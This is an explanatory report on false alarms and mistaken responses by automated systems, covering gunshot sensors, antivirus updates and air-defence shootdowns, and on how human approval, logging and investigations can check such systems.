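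More time would not have helped much, because by Allen's account about 20 minutes passed between his snack and the police arriving, long enough for someone to look at the picture again or walk outside. A better design would send every cancellation to everyone who received the alert and require each person to acknowledge it. It would also attach the image and the alert's current status to any call to the police, so that a dispatcher could see both before officers arrived expecting a gun.

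### What counts as a false alarm from a gunshot sensor

Everyone at Kenwood soon agreed that the alarm was false, but people often never find out whether a gunshot sensor's alert was. ShotSpotter, the best-known system, uses microphones on rooftops and lamp posts, and locates a bang from small differences in when the sound reaches each one. Software classifies the sound as gunfire or something else. A reviewer at the company then listens to the recording and looks at the sound wave, usually for less than a minute, before sending an alert to the police or dismissing it.

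Chicago's Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts that the company's reviewers had approved as probable gunfire between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, about 9%. Excluding the roughly 8,300 alerts with no recorded outcome, the share is about 11%.

ShotSpotter replied that the Inspector General had not shown that the other alerts were wrong. It claimed 97% accuracy across all its customers, a figure checked by a consultancy it had hired. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. Officers can arrive at the scene of real gunfire and find nothing, because shooters miss, drive away and pick up their cartridge cases, and revolvers do not eject any.

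But the company's figure is also weak, because it depends on customers to report mistakes. An officer who searches a dark street and finds nothing cannot tell whether a firework or a missed shot set off the alert, and has little reason to file a complaint. Alerts that nobody challenges count in the company's favour.

A later audit, published by New York City's Comptroller in June 2024, sorted the outcomes more finely. Police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be unfounded and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. The share of false alarms depends almost entirely on how one counts those 771 alerts.

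| Definition of a false alarm | Share in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Unfounded alerts, out of all alerts | 5% |
| Unfounded alerts, out of those that police could settle | 28% |
| All alerts that police did not confirm | 87% |

The company, now called SoundThinking, objected to the audit on the same grounds as in Chicago, that an unconfirmed alert may still have been gunfire. It is right that 87% overstates the error rate. But 5% understates it, because an unconfirmed alert may also have been something else, and the middle figure is accurate only if the unsettled alerts resemble the settled ones. None of the three is strictly a false alarm rate, which would require a count of all the fireworks, backfires and slammed lids that the system picked up but did not report as gunfire.

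A better test would compare alerts with evidence that does not depend on what officers find, such as street camera footage, or would use shots and firecrackers set off at known times without the reviewers' knowledge. Such a test would also show how many of the software's errors the reviewers catch, which the audits cannot show.

Chicago's Inspector General linked 1,056 of the uncertain alerts, about 2%, to a documented police stop. Some officers also cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone there. False alerts that nobody can identify as false could therefore make people in that area look more suspicious.

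### The antivirus update that removed part of Windows

On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee sent its business customers a routine update of the patterns its antivirus software uses to recognise malicious files. One pattern, meant to detect a virus called Wecorl, also matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run many of its basic services. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the software quarantined the file, and many of the machines lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly.

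McAfee's engineers had approved the pattern, and customers had allowed the software to quarantine whatever matched it, but nobody approved each quarantine individually. McAfee withdrew the update within hours and estimated that less than 0.5% of its business customers had problems, but those affected included hospitals, police forces and a supermarket chain. Some hospitals in Rhode Island temporarily turned away emergency patients without serious injuries.

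McAfee later admitted that its staff had skipped a standard peer review of the pattern. It also admitted that none of its test machines ran Windows XP Service Pack 3 with the affected version of its software, so the automatic tests could not have found the fault.

A response is reversible in practice only if it leaves intact whatever is needed to reverse it. The program keeps quarantined files in a protected folder and can normally restore them, but in this case the computer needed the missing file to receive the repair, so administrators had to carry the file from desk to desk on a disc or memory stick.

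Rollback, a return to the last version that worked, has a similar limit. It protects computers that have not yet installed the update but does not repair the ones that have. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The update made the program crash rather than misidentify a file, but like McAfee's, it spread because it went to everyone at once.

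### How staged release limits the damage

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of machines, watches them for a while and then widens the group. Suppose a bad pattern disables a set-up found on 5% of a million computers. Releasing it to all million computers at once would break 50,000 of them, while releasing it first to a random 1% would break about 500, and the company could stop there if it noticed the problem.

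Whether the company notices the problem depends on which computers are in the first group. If one computer in 20 has the vulnerable set-up, the chance that a random group of 100 includes none of them is only about 0.6%. If one in 200 has it, that chance rises to about 61%, and the company would probably go ahead with the wider release. McAfee's test machines did not include the vulnerable set-up.

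Staging an update means that the last machines to receive it wait longer for protection against a new virus. A company can shorten the wait when an attack is spreading, but that is also when it is most likely to make a hasty mistake. Since its 2024 failure, CrowdStrike has staged this kind of update, and in 2025 Microsoft began to require security companies in its partner programme to release updates to Windows machines gradually and monitor the results.

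Many security products can also run a new rule in audit mode, which only logs what the rule would have done. An administrator can then see which harmless programs the rule would have blocked. A warship's crew could similarly set a doctrine statement to only raise alerts during a few days of ordinary traffic before allowing it to fire.

### Approval for the actions that are hardest to undo

Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint lets an organisation choose how much the software may do by itself. Under full automation, it removes malicious files without human approval. Under an intermediate setting, it still does so in most places, but a person must approve any change to files in the operating system's core folders, where a mistake like McAfee's would do the most harm.

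Human approval would have helped in 2010 only if the administrator had evidence besides the virus's name. Malware does sometimes hide in svchost.exe or use its name, so a single alert would have looked plausible. The administrator could have exposed the mistake by comparing the file with a clean copy from Microsoft, or by checking how many other machines had reported the same infection in the same few minutes. Thousands of identical alerts just after an update point to the update, much as the nonsensical missile counts of June 1980 pointed to a fault. But an administrator faced with thousands of requests may also approve them all at once.

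Microsoft's documentation has cited an internal comparison in which customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware removed than those with lower settings. This is evidence that waiting for approval reduces how much malware is removed, but the figure is the vendor's own and leaves out how many legitimate files each group lost. Public data from 2025 and 2026 on how often analysts reject a proposed response, and how often they are right to, are hard to find. Without them it is impossible to tell whether approval in these products catches many errors or mostly adds delay.

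### Who pays for a wrong response

| Response | Time for a check | What can be undone | Who bears a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser fired at a drone | Often minutes for a surveillance drone | The airspace closure, but not the shot | The drone's owner, other aircraft, travellers |
| Police sent to a school | Minutes, or seconds if the gun is real | The dispatch, until officers arrive | The student |
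| Police sent to a gunshot alert | The length of the drive | The dispatch, until officers stop someone | People who live or walk nearby |
| File quarantined | Seconds if a virus is spreading | Usually everything, if the computer still works | The customer and those who rely on it |

In each of these rows, most of the harm from a mistake falls on someone other than the person or company that made it. A Patriot crew, by contrast, has strong reasons to avoid both errors, because it may die if it wrongly holds fire and kills its own side if it wrongly shoots. A principal who ignores a real gun would face terrible consequences, while the student bears most of the harm of a needless call. Under the formula for when to fire, a principal who weighs mainly the consequences of ignoring a gun will call the police on very weak evidence, even after a reviewer has cancelled the alert if the cancellation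 is easy to miss.

Better labels will not change that incentive, but a graded response can make it less dangerous. The antivirus program can suspend a suspicious file before removing it. The laser's operators can follow a slow drone with the camera while someone calls the other agencies that fly there. At Kenwood, staff could have kept people indoors for two minutes while the safety team confirmed by phone what it had seen. The police could have been on their way during the call in case the gun was real.

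## What is recorded, who reviews it and whether the lessons hold

The principal at Kenwood High School called for police about an alert that the safety team had already cancelled. To find out why, a reviewer would need to know what the principal's screen showed at that moment, which a list of alerts and cancellations does not include. Lacking a record of what the operator saw can also prevent reviewers from finding the cause of a mistaken missile launch.

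### What a useful record contains

A reviewer needs to reconstruct what the crew could have known, what its orders were and how it decided. The record should include raw sensor data as well as the track history, because software may have dropped an echo or merged two aircraft into one track. It should also include the software version, its settings and every pre-authorisation in force at the time. To understand the decision, the reviewer needs the contents of each display, the crew's messages, and a record of who approved the shot, when, and for what stated reason. Attempts to stop the shot should also be recorded, even if they failed.

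The log below is invented. It continues the example of the damaged friendly fighter, with the ship in semi-automatic mode.

| Time | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 17:05:00 | Captain activates rule 7, semi-automatic, until 18:00. Software 9.2, settings file 41 | Which orders and software were in force? |
| 17:21:00 | Track 2217 appears at 40 km, 250 m/s, height 150 m. Recorder saves raw radar data | Did the track match what the radar received? |
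| 17:21:04 | No IFF reply. Ship's receiver last passed a self-test at 14:10 | Was the aircraft silent, or was the receiver broken? |
| 17:22:00 | 25 km. Track meets rule 7. Software changes label from "unknown" to "assumed missile" | Who or what applied the label, and on what evidence? |
| 17:22:03 | Console 3 shows a red symbol, range and speed. Track history window closed | What could the approver see? |
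| 17:22:20 | Voice, console 5: "Are the strike aircraft all back?" No answer | Did anyone raise a doubt? |
| 17:22:31 | Officer A approves at console 3. Reason: "inbound missile" | Who approved, when and why? |
| 17:22:32 | Two missiles leave the ship | How long after approval did the ship fire? |
| 17:22:38 | Voice, console 5: "Hold fire" | Did anyone try to stop it? |
| 17:22:44 | Console 3 sends abort command. Neither missile acknowledges it | Why did the attempt fail? |
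| 17:22:47 | Track 2217 disappears at 13 km | What happened to the target? |

If the log recorded only "no IFF reply", a reviewer would look to the aircraft for the cause. Because it also records the time of the last self-test, the reviewer can see that nobody had tested the ship's receiver for three hours and knows to examine that too.

### What a button press proves

The approval entry proves only that someone pressed a button at a console where Officer A had logged in, not that A examined the track. A had 28 seconds after the red symbol appeared but may have used them for something else, and the stated reason just repeats the machine's label. The closed history window is more informative, because opening it would have shown that the aircraft came from the strike area, but A might have looked at a neighbour's screen.

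A reviewer can learn more from a series of decisions than from a single entry. Suppose trainers run 200 simulated engagements, 20 of them against friendly aircraft that the system has mislabelled. An officer who approves all 200 has caught none of the errors, however long each approval took. One who refuses 15 of the 20 wrong engagements and two of the 180 right ones is clearly checking them. In a similar test used by airport security services, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An air defence unit would have to keep such tests in a simulator, because a false track on a live console could lead to a real launch.

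### Clocks, tampering and storage

Published accounts of the Gettysburg shootdown disagree by about a minute on when the ship fired, although its two launches were only 40 seconds apart. Even small clock errors can change the apparent order of events. If the voice recorder in the invented log ran seven seconds fast, someone actually called "hold fire" a second before the missiles left. A clock that gains one part in 100,000 is almost a second fast after a day. Ships can take the time from navigation satellites, but an enemy may jam the signal, so the recorder should log when each device last synchronised and how far it had drifted.

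The recorder can expose tampering by attaching a digital fingerprint to each entry, computed from that entry and the fingerprint before it. Anyone who alters an old entry must then recompute all the later fingerprints. Someone who controls the whole log could do this, so the ship should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an organisation outside its chain of command. These measures don't help if the recorder is off or broken, as the Patriot battalion's recorders reportedly were when one of its batteries shot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

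Raw radar data fill storage quickly, and a system may overwrite them within days unless a rule preserves them. If the rule preserves data only after a launch, reviewers lose the data from every case in which an operator refused to fire. The data also need to be kept until legal claims are settled. The United States and Iran did not settle their case over Flight 655 until 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown.

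### Running a statistical model again

A reviewer can check a doctrine statement by comparing each of its conditions with the track. Software that learned from examples is harder to check because it may combine its inputs through millions of learned numbers. With the same version, settings and data, the reviewer can usually run it again and get the same label, though random steps or different hardware may change a borderline result. The reviewer can also change one input at a time. If the label changes from "missile" to "aircraft" when the speed drops from 250 to 240 metres a second, speed mattered in that case. The reviewer cannot tell from this test why the software draws the line there, or whether the operator would have refused if the display had shown how close the result was.

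Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that a certificate issued before deployment means less once a weapon's software has adapted to new data in the field. A reviewer also could not reproduce the weapon's decision unless the recorder had saved the model as it was at that moment. The article acknowledges that the weapons in its examples from Ukraine had not adapted in this way.

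Congress heard about these problems on 16 September 2026. The official hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, none of whom represented the Pentagon. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions. Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance discussed the approval button. Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher, discussed the difficulty of auditing statistical AI and reconstructing what it did. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA discussed the limited ability to tell whether AI had contributed to a strike.

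There is some support for Klasing's concern. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the Pentagon, when asked about reported AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Hehir is campaigning for binding rules and does not explain why the Pentagon could not tell. If the Pentagon's answer was accurate, the records did not even show which software had contributed.

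The war with Iran made such records more important. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times what they could previously process, according to an article in Just Security. That averages one every 86 seconds, but teams work in parallel and may have studied some targets long before, so the average does not show how carefully anyone checked. A log of each approval could help show that. The same article discusses the strike on a school in Minab, which nobody has publicly attributed to an AI error. Commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation when the article appeared. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that, a week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials about possible faulty AI-assisted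 operations.

### Logging duties in Europe and the United States

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A reviewer could therefore learn who confirmed a wrong match, but not necessarily what they looked at or why they agreed. The minimum list also does not cover searches that produced no match, which a reviewer would need to count missed identifications.

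Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Providers must also report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights, to the authorities. An error that a human reviewer catches in time would not normally count as a serious incident. These duties have the same exclusions and start dates as the Act's rules on human oversight.

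The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons calls for technology that relevant staff can audit, but it has no comparable list of what a weapon must record when it fires and sets no minimum storage period. It also does not apply to science and technology research, an official told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. Some targeting software may also fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, any logging duty for weapons would also cover the software that recommended the target.

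The update the White House ordered in June could add such a duty. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating". However, the reasons he gave were new threats and lessons from Iran. The draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, NOTUS reports. The value of that requirement would depend on whether "incident" includes a wrong engagement that an operator stopped.

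MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a narrower rule, an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 that requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. These records could help a reviewer trace a fault introduced during development, but they don't cover what happened during an engagement.

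A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone systems requires officials who deny a request to use one to document their reasons and send them to a central task force. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the announcement as reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, mentions no equivalent duty for officials who approve a request. The memorandum concerns permission to use a system, not individual shots, and approvals still involve safety and legal reviews that leave records. But an official under time pressure now has an extra reason to approve. A useful record must also identify the version of an order as well as its title, because Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of recent counter-drone guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

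Someone also has to read the records. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff the department's responsible AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, according to GAO findings reported in WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

### Who can investigate, and with what powers

A single shootdown can lead to several reviews. The table lists the usual powers of each, using the US armed forces as the model for military reviews.

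| Review | What it can compel | What it usually publishes | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command inquiry | Evidence from service members, though suspects may stay silent | Whatever the command releases | New orders, training or discipline |
| Safety investigation | Access to wreckage and equipment data | A full report in civil cases, much less in military ones | Recommendations, without blame |
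| Criminal or disciplinary case | Witnesses and documents, but not the accused's testimony | Verdict and much of the trial, except for secret evidence | Punishment or acquittal |
| Inspector general | The department's own records | A report, often redacted | Recommendations that the department can reject |
| Foreign or international inquiry | Little inside the country that fired | A public report | Diplomatic pressure or claims for compensation |

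A command inquiry can start within hours, while memories are fresh, but the officers who run or approve it may share responsibility for what went wrong. They do not always protect themselves. Vice Admiral Wikoff, for example, admitted his own failure when he approved the Gettysburg investigation.

Under international civil aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. Iran therefore led the inquiry after its own forces shot down an airliner, and it withheld much of the evidence. Kazakhstan leads the inquiry into the Azerbaijan Airlines crash, although any record of the firing decision would be in Russia.

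Outside investigators can establish a great deal without the shooter's help. After a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, the Dutch Safety Board identified the type of weapon from physical evidence. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence for their part in bringing down the aircraft. But neither the Board nor the court obtained testimony from the missile crew, so the public still does not know what the crew saw on its screen or who gave the order.

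### Fear of blame and the case for secrecy

An operator who skipped a check has a reason not to admit it to someone who can recommend punishment. US military safety boards can therefore promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders cannot use the testimony to discipline them. A separate legal investigation has to collect its own evidence. This encourages candour, but families and the public may never learn the most useful testimony.

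Witnesses who are promised confidentiality can still misremember. Members of the Vincennes crew may have picked up the same wrong figures from each other or from the ship's report, so investigators should secure the machine data and take separate statements before a crew discusses the event.

Secrecy can also distort the public account by making an operator look more responsible than the full evidence would. This may happen when a sensor's weaknesses are secret but the operator's mistakes are not.

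Militaries have good reasons to keep some details secret. An enemy who knew that a ship's rule ignored tracks slower than 200 metres a second could send slower missiles, and one who knew how often IFF failed could time an attack to exploit the confusion. The reasons for secrecy about a particular fault weaken once it is repaired. They rarely justify withholding whether the approver had independent evidence or whether a promised repair has been made. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the full record and publish those answers without revealing the thresholds. The Defense Science Board did something close to this in 2005, when it published an unclassified summary of its criticisms of Patriot and kept the detailed report secret.

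### The Inspector General's review of May 2026

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The plan dealt mainly with strikes rather than air defence, but one objective was to reduce target misidentification and the biases that contribute to it. Another was a shared database of incidents. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the objectives by the deadline of 30 September 2025.

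The department made progress until February 2025. By then, according to the main text of the review, seven objectives were mostly complete and four were partly complete, though an appendix lists six and five. That month, two senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing much of the programme. By April 2026, the defense secretary had announced no decision, but the Army had stopped funding the database, many specialists had left, and the steering committee had stopped meeting.

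It is hard to know how much the database would have helped. The review describes it in one place as on track for first use in October 2025, and in another as still unusable in tests. But without it or a replacement, the civilian protection centre lacks the tool meant to collect lessons from different commands.

Under the plan, the Joint Staff also had to standardise the terms for degrees of certainty in operations and intelligence doctrine. It added standard terms throughout its doctrine, but the Department of Defense Inspector General objected that doctrine is only advice and that the Joint Staff had not set the level of confidence a commander needs for positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had never required this. It seems right about the plan's wording, but two commanders who agree on what "likely" means may still disagree on whether "likely" is enough to fire.

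The evaluators had a legal right to records, but officials refused to let them observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress. Both recommendations were unresolved at publication. The first was that the Joint Staff help provide sample materials, such as a positive identification policy. The second was that the department develop a plan to comply with the laws on civilian harm. The under secretary for policy said this was unnecessary because the department already complied.

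Some critics doubt the watchdog's independence. An article in Just Security notes that the office began the review on its own initiative in late 2024 but finished it after the sudden dismissal of the inspector general, whose successor had earlier links to the Trump administration. A former head of harm assessment at the civilian protection centre called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Any bias towards the department would make the office's criticisms of it more credible. The Intercept (2026) reported in August that Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers had accused the Pentagon in July of leaving itself unable to meet its legal duties.

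### Whether the lessons of 1988 and 2003 held in 2024

After the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024, investigators found problems with IFF, the shared air picture and training. The details differ in each case, so this may not be the same lesson forgotten twice.

| Area | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | An operator's misplaced range gate linked a military reply to an airliner | The Tornado's transponder failed, and encrypted IFF worked poorly across the force | The ship's own equipment kept old replies and missed new ones |
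| Shared air picture | Ships shared the track, but not the doubts aboard USS Sides | Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships lacked the links to match tracks | The links existed, but the crew wrongly believed they were working |
| Training | An officer without the full qualification held a key post | Crews practised fixed drills and learned to trust the system | The ship had barely trained with the carrier's group |

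One way to tell whether two accidents share a fault, or are only described in similar terms, is to ask whether the remedy for the first would have prevented the second. For the IFF failures, it mostly would not have. A range gate that moved with the aircraft would have helped the Vincennes but not a Tornado whose transponder had failed. The RAF's proposed check after take-off could have caught the Tornado's fault, but the jets near Gettysburg might have passed the same check, because the fault was in the ship. The clearer altitude display that Admiral Crowe suggested in 1988 would not have helped Gettysburg's crew in 2024 either, because it would have shown the aircraft descending, as the crew expected a missile to do.

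The shared picture is better evidence of a recurring problem. In both 1988 and 2024, people on another ship had reason to think the aircraft was harmless, but this did not stop the captain who fired. The equipment had improved greatly in between. A firm rule requiring any unit with a conflicting identification to announce it, and the shooter to answer, might have prevented both shootdowns. It would probably not have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, because two batteries and a command centre agreed that it was a missile.

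The Patriot programme is the strongest case of a repeated fault. Tests revealed classification problems before the 2003 shootdowns, and similar errors were still occurring in software tests when Hawley wrote in 2017. The public evidence cannot show whether the same software flaw caused them all, but crews still had to spot wrong classifications, and many remained poorly prepared to do so.

Training findings are weaker evidence, because investigators can nearly always think of an exercise that would have prepared a crew better. The comparison also covers only accidents, so any shootdowns prevented by the changes made after 1988 or 2003 would not appear in the table.

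### Near misses and correct refusals

If operators catch 998 of 1,000 wrong labels, as in the earlier example, the accident files contain two shootdowns. The files would also contain two if operators caught only eight of ten wrong labels, a miss rate of 20% instead of 0.2%.

To tell two such forces apart, a reviewer needs all four outcomes of a proposed engagement.

| | Operator approves | Operator refuses |
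|---|---|---|
| Harmless object | Wrong shot: usually an inquiry | Correct refusal: often no report |
| Real threat | Correct shot: a combat report | Missed threat: an inquiry if it does damage |

Civil aviation has long collected reports of near misses. In the United States, NASA receives confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The reports help explain how mistakes happen, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate because people choose what to report.

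To estimate a rate, reviewers need either a complete count from automatic logs or a random sample. If they examined 300 refusals at random and none involved a real threat, they could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all refusals did. The sample should include routine cases as well as dramatic ones, and should separate busy nights from quiet ones, since an operator who checks well when the sky is empty may not do so during an attack.

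Some objects, such as a drone that flies away before anyone can trace its owner, will remain unidentified after the operator refuses to fire. Reviewers should count these cases separately. If they recorded every refusal that led to no visible damage as correct, an operator who never approved anything could appear to be the best in the force.
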